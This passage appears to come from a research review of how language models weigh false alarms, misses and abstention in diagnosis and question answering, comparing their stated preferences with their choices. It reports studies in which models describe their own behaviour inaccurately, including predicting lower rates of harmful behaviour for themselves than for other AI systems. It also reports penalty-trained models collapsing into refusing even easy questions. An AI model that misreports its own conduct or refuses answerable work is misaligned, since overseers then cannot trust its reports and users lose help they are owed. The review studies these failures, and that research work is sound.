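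Unfinished replies can also distort the score. An early SmolLM3 checkpoint scored better at the 75% threshold than any of the twelve. Almost all of its replies were cut off at the length limit, and the grader counted many of these as abstentions.

When the prompt asked for either an answer or the words "I abstain", the two grading methods disagreed on only 0.4% of replies, which nearly solves the grading problem. But the instruction also raised abstention from 20% to 91%, so a researcher who adds it to make replies easier to grade also changes the behaviour being measured.

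## Do models' accounts of their preferences match their choices?

Asking a model how it weighs the two errors takes one prompt, while working this out by comparing its choices with its probabilities across several thresholds and wordings takes hundreds. If the model's answer were reliable, a hospital could use it to check the relative weights the model was applying.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin and colleagues compared the costs that models reported, the costs that best explained their diagnoses, and the costs that a prompt told them to use. For most models, the reported costs predicted their decisions poorly. Instructed costs usually moved the decisions in the right direction, but often by the wrong amount.

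The researchers used the same diagnoses and models as in the four medical tasks described earlier, and again asked for the probability and the decision in separate contexts. For the decision, they asked each model whether it could decide on the diagnosis, and what it would decide if it had to. They counted a "no" to the first question as a deferral.

### Recovering costs from diagnoses

The researchers recovered each model's costs with the method described earlier, which finds the costs that make its choices most probable. It allows for occasional slips by making the chance of each action proportional to

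e^(−expected cost)

Suppose the penalty is 2 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 1 for deferring. For a patient with a 15% chance of disease, the expected penalty is 1.5 for ruling the disease out, 1.7 for diagnosing it and 1 for deferring. The formula gives about a 29% chance of ruling the disease out, 24% of diagnosing it and 48% of deferring.

Doubling all three costs would raise the chance of deferring to about 62% without changing which action is best. The overall size of the fitted costs therefore reflects how reliably the model picks its best option, and only their ratios describe its trade-offs.

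### What the models reported

To get the self-reports, the researchers told each model that it was helping to design a diagnostic support system and asked it to give a number for each of the three costs. In a second version, they asked about a particular patient. They then worked out which decision the reported costs required, given the model's own probability, and counted how often the model had made that decision.

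| Model | Match with costs reported in general | Match with costs reported for the patient | Match with costs recovered from choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

All the models tended to exaggerate how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, compared with what their choices implied. At both reasoning settings, GPT-5 also exaggerated how bad deferring was.

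An error in the reported deferral cost alone can make a model's reported costs disagree with its decisions. Suppose a model reports costs of 1 for a false alarm, 10 for a miss and 1 for deferring. Deferring is then never the best choice, because diagnosing the disease has an expected cost below 1 for any patient with some chance of having it. If the model defers on every patient, its reported costs match none of its decisions, even if it does treat a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. A similar error may explain the most extreme result in the study. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5's reported costs matched none of its diabetes decisions, while the recovered costs matched 99%.

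The recovered costs also have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they used to score them. Even so, the general self-report matched more decisions in three of the 16 combinations of model and diagnosis. For Llama on infant crying, the self-report matched 66% of decisions and the recovered costs matched 60%. This can happen because the fitting method maximizes the probability of the choices, not the number of choices it reproduces. Llama's main problem seems to be that no single set of costs describes its decisions well.

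A bigger limitation is that the models were asked what the relative costs "should be", not which costs they use. A doctor could sincerely say that a miss should count ten times as much as a false alarm and still act as though it counted three times as much. The results show that a model's opinion about the right trade-off is a poor guide to its behaviour, but a model might do better if asked to describe its own decisions.

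*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested small models from four families on choices between two drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes such as safety and efficacy. In the same reply as its choice, the model named one attribute as the one that had mattered most.

Freedman and Toni estimated the weight of each attribute from one set of choices and tested the estimates on another. The weights predicted 80% of the new choices, so the models were fairly systematic. But the attribute a model named matched the one that best explained its choice only 61% of the time. Asking the models to score each attribute in a fresh context gave the same figure. Some mismatches may be trivial, since two attributes can matter almost equally. When one of the four attributes was irrelevant (the symmetry of a drug's packaging), the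 models named it in only 0.3% of cases.

### What changed when the prompt stated the costs

Yamin and colleagues next stated the costs of a false alarm, a miss and a deferral in the decision prompt, and inferred the costs implied by the new choices. They measured how far each cost ratio moved from the model's baseline towards the stated ratio, using the logarithmic scale described earlier. If the baseline ratio is 2 and the stated ratio is 9, a new ratio of 4.5 falls short, 15 overshoots, and 1.5 moves in the wrong direction.

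GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to land close to the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to fall short, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. The ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 25% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and more than 25% for DeepSeek-R1. The ratio of a miss to a false alarm moved the wrong way more often than the ratio of a deferral to a false alarm.

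A move in the wrong direction can be small. If a model's ratio starts at 8, the prompt states 9 and the ratio falls to 7.5, it has moved away from the target by about half the original distance. Without the option to defer, the model's threshold would rise only from 11.1% to 11.8%, which would affect very few patients.

The costs inferred from these new choices reproduced 74% to 77% of the choices. This percentage compares the choices with the costs each model seems to have adopted, not with those in the prompt, so it doesn't measure compliance. It suggests that the models mostly applied a rule, though often not the one they had been given.

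Yamin and colleagues also predicted how much each model would reduce the total cost of its decisions if it kept its reported beliefs and adopted the stated costs exactly. These predictions correlated with the actual reductions at 0.56. When the researchers used the recovered costs instead of the stated ones, the correlation rose to 0.91. Some of this rise is unsurprising, since they had estimated the recovered costs from the same decisions. Still, it suggests that the models fell short mainly because they adopted the stated costs imperfectly, and less because their choices were erratic.

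Stating the costs may also have affected the models' beliefs. Adding costs to the request for a probability typically changed the answers by 11 to 22 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 points when the researchers repeated the request without costs. Llama's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed the most. Using these altered probabilities in the analysis gave broadly similar results.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones have followed stated ratios more closely, as GPT-5.4 did in the triage tests.

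### Why supplying a probability changed the apparent preferences

If beliefs and preferences are separate, giving a model a better probability should change only its belief. Yamin and colleagues tested this by adding a reference probability, calculated from patient data or a network specified by clinicians, to the decision prompt. They predicted the effect on total cost by replacing the model's belief with this number and keeping its recovered costs fixed. The predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual effects (−0.26), but the correlation was 0.75 when the researchers also let the costs change.

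Adding a model's own earlier estimate to the prompt also made it more decisive, even though the estimate came from the same description of the patient. The penalty for deferring, as inferred from the model's choices, therefore rose relative to the penalty for a false alarm. Suppose a model defers on a patient when it sees only the description, but rules the disease out when the prompt adds its earlier estimate of 15%. If it believed the probability was 15% both times, the change can only be explained by deferring having become less attractive.

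This pattern could have several causes. The question in the prompt is whether the model *can* make a decision, and a printed probability may make the available information seem sufficient. The prompt also describes the probability only as one that "has been estimated", without identifying it as the model's own, so the model may treat it as someone else's assessment and be less likely to test further.

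Another possibility is that the model's preferences didn't change. Without a printed number, it may have acted on a vaguer belief, or on one that differed from its report. The printed number would then have replaced that belief, which would look like a change in preferences because the researchers assumed the belief had been 15% all along. The recovered costs explained the models' choices much better when the prompt included their own estimates, reproducing 85% to 100% of decisions, compared with 61% to 82% without them.

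Whichever explanation is right, a cost ratio estimated under one prompt may not apply under another. A hospital that adds a risk score to its prompts should measure the model's behaviour again with the score included.

### Models trained to have a preference

The best evidence that models can describe their own preferences comes from experiments in which researchers create the preference, so they know the right answer. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices and then asked them about their attitude to risk. Models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they decide between two lotteries, according to the summary in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

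Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could give more detailed accounts. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each making a different kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, chose between condos. For each character, the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, and generated 50 choices that followed from those weights. The weights never appeared in the training examples.

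The researchers used the models' choices between new options to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate contexts, they asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute. The correlation between reported and learned weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. For the versions that hadn't been trained on these weights, it was 0.10 and about zero, so common sense doesn't explain the result.

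Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters. The correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Accuracy also improved for weights they hadn't trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. The starting figures are weak evidence that the models knew their own weights, because a model that chooses conventionally can describe its weights by describing what most people want.

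These results are compatible with the poor self-reports in the diagnosis study, partly because a correlation doesn't test whether the numbers are on the right scale. Suppose a model's choices imply that a miss is 2, 4 and 8 times as bad as a false alarm for three diseases, but it reports 10, 20 and 40. The correlation is perfect, but every reported ratio is five times too high. A hospital that relied on the reports would expect the model to diagnose far more patients than it does. The description "risk-seeking" is even less precise, because it doesn't specify a threshold.

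It isn't clear how the trained models produce accurate reports. Plunkett and colleagues say that the models may be introspecting, or that training on the choices may have also taught them a matching description. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small change to a model's weights was enough to produce this kind of self-description, but that the internal basis of the description was specific to one domain. A model that accurately describes how it chooses between lotteries may therefore be wrong about how it chooses treatments for patients.

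#### Evidence that reports and choices are separate

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the effect on the models' answers to two risk questionnaires and on their behavior in two games where a player can keep collecting rewards at a growing risk of losing them.

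Adjustments based on descriptions of a risk-taking or adventurous personality changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but never clearly changed behaviour in the games. Adjustments based on the models' own riskier and safer choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests and had little effect on questionnaire answers. Combining the two kinds of adjustment made a model report more caution while taking more risk, or the reverse, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model.

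In Betley and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, training models on choices also changed how they described themselves. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that training may strengthen an otherwise weak link between choices and self-descriptions. If so, the trained models' success is weak evidence that ordinary models describe themselves accurately.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked nine ordinary models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, to predict how often, in various situations, they would do things such as give in when a user disputes a correct answer. The correlation between their predictions and the measured rates was only 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions.

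A model could make such predictions without knowing anything about itself, so Blandfort and Pawar also asked models what capable AI agents in general would do. These answers predicted a model's behavior at least as well as its predictions about itself did, with a correlation of 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched its behavior better still, at 0.35. Frontier models were not clearly better than smaller ones at describing themselves. When high rates were harmful, models predicted lower rates for themselves than for AI agents in general.

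The reported costs in the diagnosis study may have the same origin. A model that says misses are far worse than false alarms may be repeating a common view of medical ethics, or giving the answer that makes it look most responsible. To check, researchers could ask the model what costs a typical AI system would apply. If those matched the model's decisions as well as the costs it reported for itself, its self-report would show no special knowledge of its own behaviour.

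### How the method changes the measured gap

Models' accounts of their preferences match their choices more closely when researchers ask for both in the same conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) attributes part of this agreement to priming, because a question about a policy can act as a weak instruction to follow it. Few of the links between self-report and behaviour remained when the researchers used separate sessions. A hospital that asks a model to state its cost ratio just before making a decision may change the decision and learn little about what the model would have decided without the question.

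The match also depends on which answers are available. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by comparing them in pairs. They derived a second ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 dilemmas. A correlation of 1 between the two rankings means they have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation varied widely. Letting them answer "depends" or "equal preference" in the abstract comparisons raised it for many models, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. The researchers dropped these neutral answers, so the stated ranking included only comparisons in which the model had a clear preference. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them. Some were neutral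 in nearly every dilemma, which left too few choices to rank 16 values reliably.

Deferral plays a similar role in the diagnosis study. Yamin and colleagues treat deferrals as choices with their own cost, which keeps information that discarding them would lose. The result depends heavily on estimating that cost correctly. Their prompt also asks what the model would decide if it could not defer, so researchers could compare each self-report with these forced decisions and see whether the mismatch comes from how the model weighs misses against false alarms or from how readily it defers.

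Reminding a model of its stated preferences doesn't reliably make its choices match them. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's stated ranking in the system prompt before presenting the dilemmas. The match improved for a few models but worsened for many others, including all the Claude models.

Some measured gaps between what models say and what they choose aren't contradictions. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked three older models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then had them control a car that could swerve to spare five pedestrians. In one version, swerving would kill two people instead of one. A model that answers yes to the general question but refuses to swerve in this version may accept one death to save five, but not two. Similarly, a changed choice in a compliance test is inconsistent only if the payoffs still require the original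 one.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that choices in imaginary scenarios like these don't reveal preferences, because the choices have no consequences. They had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. Many models favoured shorter tasks more strongly when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models chose more consistently, although in the experiment with questions, six of the 20 models strongly preferred one position on the list.

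By this standard, the diagnoses in Yamin and colleagues' study are hypothetical too, since no patient depended on them. Like the lack of real payment discussed earlier, this matters more for claims about what a model wants than for claims about compliance. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used models' stated choices to infer which outcomes they preferred, then offered those outcomes as rewards for better work. They concluded that consistent preferences in stated choices don't show that a model will act on them elsewhere.

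Even preferences recovered from choices may not carry over to a different task. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers in one format to predict how games would end. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself would receive. A cost ratio recovered from written diagnoses could also fail to hold in a long conversation with a patient, so a hospital would need to measure the ratio in the setting where it plans to use the model.

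## Which step of the decision fails, and can it be repaired?

When a model's choice doesn't fit the stated payoffs, the model may have changed its belief after seeing them, or it may have kept its belief and misapplied the payoffs. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin and colleagues measured these two faults separately in six small open models, all versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with 2 to 12 billion parameters, then trained the models to correct both. They chose small models because many organisations can't send their data to an outside provider, or can't accept the cost and delay of using a frontier model for every decision.

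### One decision in eight wordings

The test uses 20 public datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. The researchers turned ten records from each dataset into short prose descriptions, then combined each one with the five pairs of costs described earlier and eight wordings. No prompt included the threshold.

The eight wordings come in four pairs. The table gives an example from each pair for a false alarm that costs 100 and a miss that costs 500. In every row, p is the probability of the event, and the right-hand condition holds when p is above 1/6 (16.7%).

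| Pair | Example | Act when |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention, insurance | Pay 100 to avert a loss of 600 | 600p > 100 |
| Bet, trading contract | Stake 100 to win 500 | 500p > 100 × (1 − p) |
| Contingency fee, delayed sale | Give up a certain 100 for 600 if the event occurs | 600p > 100 |
| Ratio of losses, ratio of rewards | A miss is five times as costly as a false alarm | 5p > 1 − p |

The arithmetic is nearly the same in every row, but the difference between the first and third rows could easily mislead a model. When the event is likely, the model should choose the certain option in the first row (pay the 100) and reject the certain option in the third (refuse the 100).

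### What the untrained models got wrong

The researchers used the two-step test described earlier. Each model first gives a probability from the evidence alone, then sees the payoffs and gives a second probability and a choice. The researchers counted the payoffs as misapplied if the choice contradicted the second probability.

For belief distortion, they removed the part of the gap between the two probabilities that random variation would explain:

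excess distortion = √(average gap² − gap expected from noise²)

In the earlier example, noise alone produced a gap of about 4.4 percentage points. An average gap of 6 points would give an excess of 4.1 points, and a gap of 20 points would give an excess of 19.5. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether a large penalty for misses pushed the reported probabilities up or down.

When the models had to reply without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their choices contradicted their own stated probabilities, compared with half if they had chosen at random. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones. The models stated each probability immediately before choosing, so the explanation that they acted on a different, unreported belief is less convincing here than in tests that ask for the probability and the choice in separate contexts.

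Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped the larger models apply the payoffs. Gemma 12B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B then contradicted themselves in 5% to 8% of choices. The other three models still did so in 15% to 50% of choices, even when the prompt included worked examples.

Belief distortion was harder to remove by prompting. The excess was 16 to 24 points without reasoning, and 10 to 27 points with reasoning or worked examples. A shift of 10 points can reverse a decision. If the threshold for repair is a 16.7% chance of failure, a machine with a 25% chance should be repaired, but a model that lowers its estimate to 15% after reading the costs would skip the repair.

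### Training a model on its own beliefs

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples of the desired replies. Each target reply contained the model's own average probability estimate based on the evidence alone, followed by the action that this probability required. If a model had put a student's chance of dropping out at 15% and the threshold was 9.1%, the target was "15%, intervene", whether or not the student dropped out. Training on the true outcomes would have taught the models to predict dropouts as well as to act on their predictions.

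One version of the training used only the probability and the action. Another also included reasoning, which combined the model's earlier discussion of the evidence with a correct calculation using the stated payoffs.

To test whether the models had learned a general procedure, the researchers kept five of the 20 subjects, including wildfires and heart disease, out of training. They also repeated the training eight times, leaving out two wordings each time. In four runs, the missing wordings formed a complete pair from the table, so that kind of payoff never appeared in training. In the other four, a similar wording was still included.

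Models trained without reasoning applied the payoffs almost as well to new subjects as to familiar ones. For five of the six models, the two error rates were within 3 percentage points of each other, and the sixth made fewer errors on new subjects. The models did worse on new wordings. When a whole pair was missing from training, 16% to 43% of choices still contradicted the stated probability, though fewer did than before training.

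Training with reasoning gave the best results on familiar wordings, where Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases. But when a whole pair was missing from training, Gemma E4B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 9B did worse than they had before training, when prompted to reason. The target calculations followed a fixed pattern for each wording, so the models may have learned those patterns instead of a more flexible method. For instance, a model trained on insurance could wrongly prefer the certain payment in a delayed sale.

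The pattern was reversed for beliefs. Training without reasoning reduced the excess distortion to between 2 and 12 points. New wordings added at most 2 points, but new subjects doubled or tripled the distortion. A hospital that trained a model on one department's cases would therefore need to check belief distortion again before using the model in another department, even if the costs were worded identically.

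Neither measure tests whether the probabilities are accurate, and the benchmark covers only choices between two actions with two costs.

### When a needed cost is missing

To test whether models detect an incomplete payoff, the researchers removed the cost of a false alarm, the cost of a miss, or both, from half the problems. They replaced each missing sentence with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as that an intervention takes about 45 minutes. For these problems, the correct reply named what was missing and made no decision.

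Without training or reasoning, the models identified the situation correctly in only 11% to 43% of problems. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models rarely noticed a missing cost. But half the problems were complete, so a model that always replied "enough information" would have scored about 50%. The models must therefore also have misjudged many complete problems or given unusable replies.

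Training without reasoning raised this score to 85% for the smallest Gemma model and at least 93% for the others. The trained models still chose the wrong action in 12% to 27% of the complete problems. Training them to reason through both tasks in one reply usually made their decisions worse.

The researchers therefore divided the work between two trained copies of each model. The first copy checks whether a cost is missing. If one is, it reports its probability estimate and stops. Otherwise, the problem goes to the second copy, which was trained only to reason about complete problems and makes its own estimate. The second copy misapplied the payoffs in 2% to 18% of the problems it received. When errors by either copy are counted, the system was correct on 88% to 99% of problems in five of the six models. A single copy doing both tasks was correct on 78% to 94%. The gain fits the earlier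 finding that models choose better when separate prompts handle separate steps.

The checking task may be easier than it sounds because, in every complete problem, the sentences that state a cost use the phrase "leaves you … worse off than" and the irrelevant sentences never do. A model could get nearly every answer right by detecting that phrase, even in a wording it had not seen in training. A clinic's staff would state costs in more varied ways, so the high scores may not carry over to instructions they write.

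### Training a model to abstain at a stated threshold

Moon tried a similar repair for abstention on the final OLMo 3 checkpoint, which had responded very inconsistently to stated thresholds. For 2,276 trivia questions, Moon estimated the probability that the model's own answer was correct, then trained the model to answer when that probability exceeded the threshold in the prompt and to say "I don't know" otherwise. The training prompts stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, and the test added others. Moon later trained a second version on thresholds of 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.

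The table shows the share of questions each version answered. In the last column, code applies the threshold to the estimated probability, which is the rule the training examples followed.

| Stated threshold | Trained on two thresholds | Trained on four thresholds | Rule applied in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% | 36% |
| 60% | 4% | 19% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
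| 90% | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

The first version answered fewer questions at the lenient 30% threshold than at 50%, which no consistent rule could justify. The training thresholds may be one cause. The model was trained on only two, which gave it little basis for judging what to do at 30% or 75%. At one of them, 90%, the target response was an answer for only 3% of the training questions, so the model mostly learned to abstain whenever it saw that number.

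The second version, trained on four thresholds, did better. Coverage now fell steadily as the threshold rose, and the model reversed itself on only 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. It also beat always abstaining at 40% and 60%, neither of which had appeared in training, but not at 75%. Before this run, Moon had set a stricter test, which required the decisions at each new threshold to match the coded rule for that threshold better than the rules for neighbouring ones. The model failed that test at all four new thresholds, though it may still have been following the instructed thresholds with a different estimate of its own accuracy. The extra thresholds may not explain all of the improvement, because the second version also had 50% more training examples and Moon ran it only once.

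More seriously, a short added instruction made both versions answer almost every question. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, at a threshold of 75%, the share of questions answered rose from 1% to between 93% and 94% for the first version and from about 5% to 93% for the second. The training had evidently made abstention depend on the form of the prompt as well as the threshold. When Moon stated penalties for wrong answers, which training had not covered, the first version answered 32% to 42% of the questions and didn't answer fewer as the penalty grew.

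A single run on Qwen2.5-7B went better. At the new 75% threshold, where abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3, the model scored 0.088 points per question, up from −0.054 before training. This model could answer more of the questions correctly, so its training data had more examples of when to answer under a strict rule. At the 90% threshold, 29% of its training targets were answers.

The replies in Moon's training contained no probability, whereas those in Yamin and colleagues' training gave one before the choice. This may partly explain why the cost-based training worked better. A model that has written "15%" can compare it with the payoffs, but a model that replies only with an answer or "I don't know" must estimate its chance of being right and apply the threshold without writing out either step.

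### Rewards and penalties during training

In reinforcement learning, a model generates replies without being shown the correct one. A program scores the replies, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers can therefore build a penalty for wrong answers into the score.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, adopted this method after finding that eleven frontier models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions, even when the prompt stated a 100-point penalty for a wrong answer. They used the penalty scheme described earlier, in which a wrong answer loses L points, and trained a separate model for each value of L.

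On hard mathematics problems, a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained without a penalty for wrong answers answered nearly everything and got 11.4% wrong. The version trained with a penalty of 10 abstained on 34% of the problems and got 2.75% wrong. If each wrong answer lost 10 points, the first model would average about -0.25 points per problem and the second about 0.35.

Each of these specialist models is trained for one penalty, so a user who wants a different penalty needs a different model. The model trained for a given penalty also had the best score at that penalty in only three of five cases. In the other two, a model trained for a neighbouring penalty scored higher.

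Mohamadi and colleagues also trained one model to handle all the penalties, drawing a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 for each problem and stating it in the prompt. The model's abstention rate rose with the penalty, but by only 8 percentage points over the full range, compared with 34 points across the specialists. A model trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average, scored slightly better. The researchers suggest that the combined model treated the changing penalties partly as random noise in its rewards.

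Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, had even less success training a model to follow a stated threshold. They drew a new threshold between 0 and 100% for every training problem, put it in the prompt and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. The trained model abstained at about the same rate whatever the threshold. It declined problems at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at 100%. The researchers call these experiments preliminary, and the results cover only 60 training steps.

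#### Why penalties can lead to constant refusal

A model trained with penalties may stop answering altogether, even on questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain how in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

Suppose the model answers a question with probability P, and an answer would be correct with probability q. The training signal that raises or lowers its tendency to answer is proportional to

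P × (1 − P) × [q − (1 − q) × L]

The part in square brackets is the average score for answering, which is positive when the model should answer. But the factor P × (1 − P) shrinks towards zero as the model stops answering. It is 0.25 at P = 50% and about 0.001 at P = 0.1%, so the signal is about 250 times weaker. At that point the model answers so rarely that training has few chances to reward it for answering.

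Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which should pull a refusing model back. Che and colleagues prove that the pull from the usual form of this penalty contains the same factor, so it fades at the same rate.

A model handles every question with the same internal mechanisms, so it can't adjust its behaviour on each one separately. When most of the training questions are too hard, learning to refuse those also makes the model refuse easy ones, not just the questions it is likely to get wrong.

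Che and colleagues produced this collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B. They tracked 500 easy questions, which the model could answer with 94% to 97% accuracy. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from essentially 100% to below 1%. When the researchers removed the rewards and penalties for hard questions from training, the median for the easy ones stayed at 100%, so the hard questions had caused the collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as quickly and began to answer again only after more than 6,000 steps.

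These results show that collapse can happen but don't establish how often it does. The researchers had chosen a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and the model had to use its first word to indicate whether it would answer, before any reasoning. Mohamadi and colleagues' mathematics model could reason first, and with a penalty of 10 it continued to answer most problems, although answering everything at the untrained model's accuracy would have lost points. On logic puzzles, however, their model with a penalty of 20 ended up refusing everything. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% and later fell back to 10%.

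A common training method can also change the penalty without the developer noticing. It samples a group of replies to the same question, subtracts the group's average score from each reply's score, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose 63 of 64 replies abstain and the other is wrong. The wrong reply gets an adjusted score of about −7.9 whether the penalty was 1 or 9, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. Che and colleagues show that when answers are this rare, the method trains every model towards a threshold of 50%, although a penalty of 4.5 should give a threshold of 82%. Wu and colleagues used this kind of method in their failed experiment, so it may have weakened the effect of their thresholds, but they didn't test that explanation.

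#### Training the confidence report

Wu and colleagues and Che and colleagues both got better results when they trained the model to estimate its chance of being right and left the decision to a rule applied afterwards. The model attempts every question during this training, so it can't stop learning by refusing to answer.

Wu and colleagues derived their reward from the scoring rule itself. For a reported confidence c, they worked out the points the model would earn at each possible threshold if it answered whenever c was high enough, then averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100%. The result is

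reward = 2c − c² for a correct answer, −c² for a wrong one

If the true chance of being correct is q and the reported confidence is c, the average reward is 2cq − c², which is highest when c equals q. When the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, reporting 50% gives 0.45, and reporting 100% gives 0.40. The reward therefore encourages accurate confidence reports without giving the model a threshold.

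This reward gives credit for correct answers as well as accurate confidence. Che and colleagues show that both are needed, because a reward for accurate confidence alone can favour worse answers. A model with a 30% chance of being right can't expect a perfect confidence score, even if it reports 30%, because the outcome is uncertain. It could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and reporting zero confidence. Che and colleagues recommend giving correct answers somewhat more weight than Wu and colleagues' formula does, because that formula gives almost no reward for improving on questions the model nearly always gets wrong.

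The method worked well on material like that used in training. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model assigned higher confidence to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one 90% of the time. The figure was 79% for the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and 71% for GPT-5. The method also produced slightly higher accuracy than ordinary training (39.5% against 36.1%).

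Che and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, trained in a similar way, reached 94% accuracy and answered 98% of the questions in their test. They measured its confidence by training a simple probe on its internal activations, so they haven't shown that the model would state the same confidence in words. Training a model to state its confidence can fail. In Moon's experiments, two of three OLMo 3 runs ended with the model reporting 29% confidence for nearly every answer, although a run on Qwen2.5-7B produced usable estimates.

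### Applying the threshold outside the model

If the payoffs are available as numbers, ordinary code can apply the threshold, as described earlier. The system can then ask the model for a probability without mentioning the payoffs, so they can't distort its estimate. Yamin and colleagues used the same calculation to determine which actions to train their models to choose. Training is more useful when the costs appear only in prose that code can't easily read, or when the model has to notice that a cost is missing.

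An external threshold also guarantees that a model never answers more questions as the rule becomes stricter, because every answer with more than a 90% chance of being correct also has more than a 50% chance. Moon applied one to the twelve small checkpoints that had barely responded to thresholds in their prompts. The share of questions they answered fell from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. With the "I abstain" line in the prompt, the same checkpoints had answered 7% to 9% at all three thresholds. The external rule earned clearly more points at 50%, but there was no clear difference at 75% and only a small one at 90%.

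The guarantee covers how many questions the system answers, but it doesn't ensure that those answers earn points. That requires accurate probabilities, which Moon's models did not produce. The conversion to calibrated probabilities mentioned earlier therefore relied on answers that a grader had marked right or wrong. If answers with a raw confidence of 95% were right 60% of the time, the code would treat that raw confidence as a 60% probability of being right.

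The final OLMo 3 checkpoint's average score at a threshold of 75% depended heavily on this step. Always abstaining would have scored 0.

| Marked answers used for the conversion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (raw confidence) | −0.887 |
| 100 | −0.042 |
| 200 | +0.023 |
| 2,540 | +0.036 |

A few hundred marked answers were enough for a small gain, and using ten times as many added little more. The correction works only while new cases resemble the marked ones, as is also true of the thresholds researchers fitted to reviewed triage cases.

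Moon took a conversion based on one set of factual questions, TriviaQA, and tested it on another, PopQA. The external threshold of 75% let through answers to 29% of the PopQA questions. Only about 52% of those answers were right, so the checkpoints would on average have scored better by never answering. They would also have scored better with the "I abstain" line. The threshold fell in the wrong place because a given level of confidence corresponded to a different accuracy on PopQA, although the change of dataset didn't affect which answers the models were more confident about.

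Training the confidence report didn't solve this problem. When Wu and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA, it ranked its answers better than before training, but its stated confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 46 percentage points on average. It answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. With a 50% confidence threshold, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 54% of the questions, whereas always abstaining would have been right on 94%. The researchers present the result as evidence that calibration transfers to new subjects. The improvement in ranking did transfer, but a user who relied on the 50% threshold would have received mostly false answers.

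Specialist models may do better than an external threshold when the penalty for errors is large. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their specialists with a model trained to state its confidence, using a threshold to filter that model's answers. The two approaches did equally well on mathematics when errors carried no penalty, but the specialists scored higher when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was large. Training with a penalty can change how a model works on a problem as well as which answers it gives, while a threshold can only filter answers the model has already produced.

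It also matters whether the questions used to set the threshold are easier or harder than the ones it is applied to. When Moon reversed the test and used PopQA answers to set the threshold for TriviaQA, the system answered only 11% of the questions at 75%, but still scored slightly above always abstaining. A user who can't collect marked answers from the intended setting may therefore lose less by setting the threshold on harder questions than on easier ones, since the system is then likely to abstain too often rather than give too many wrong answers.
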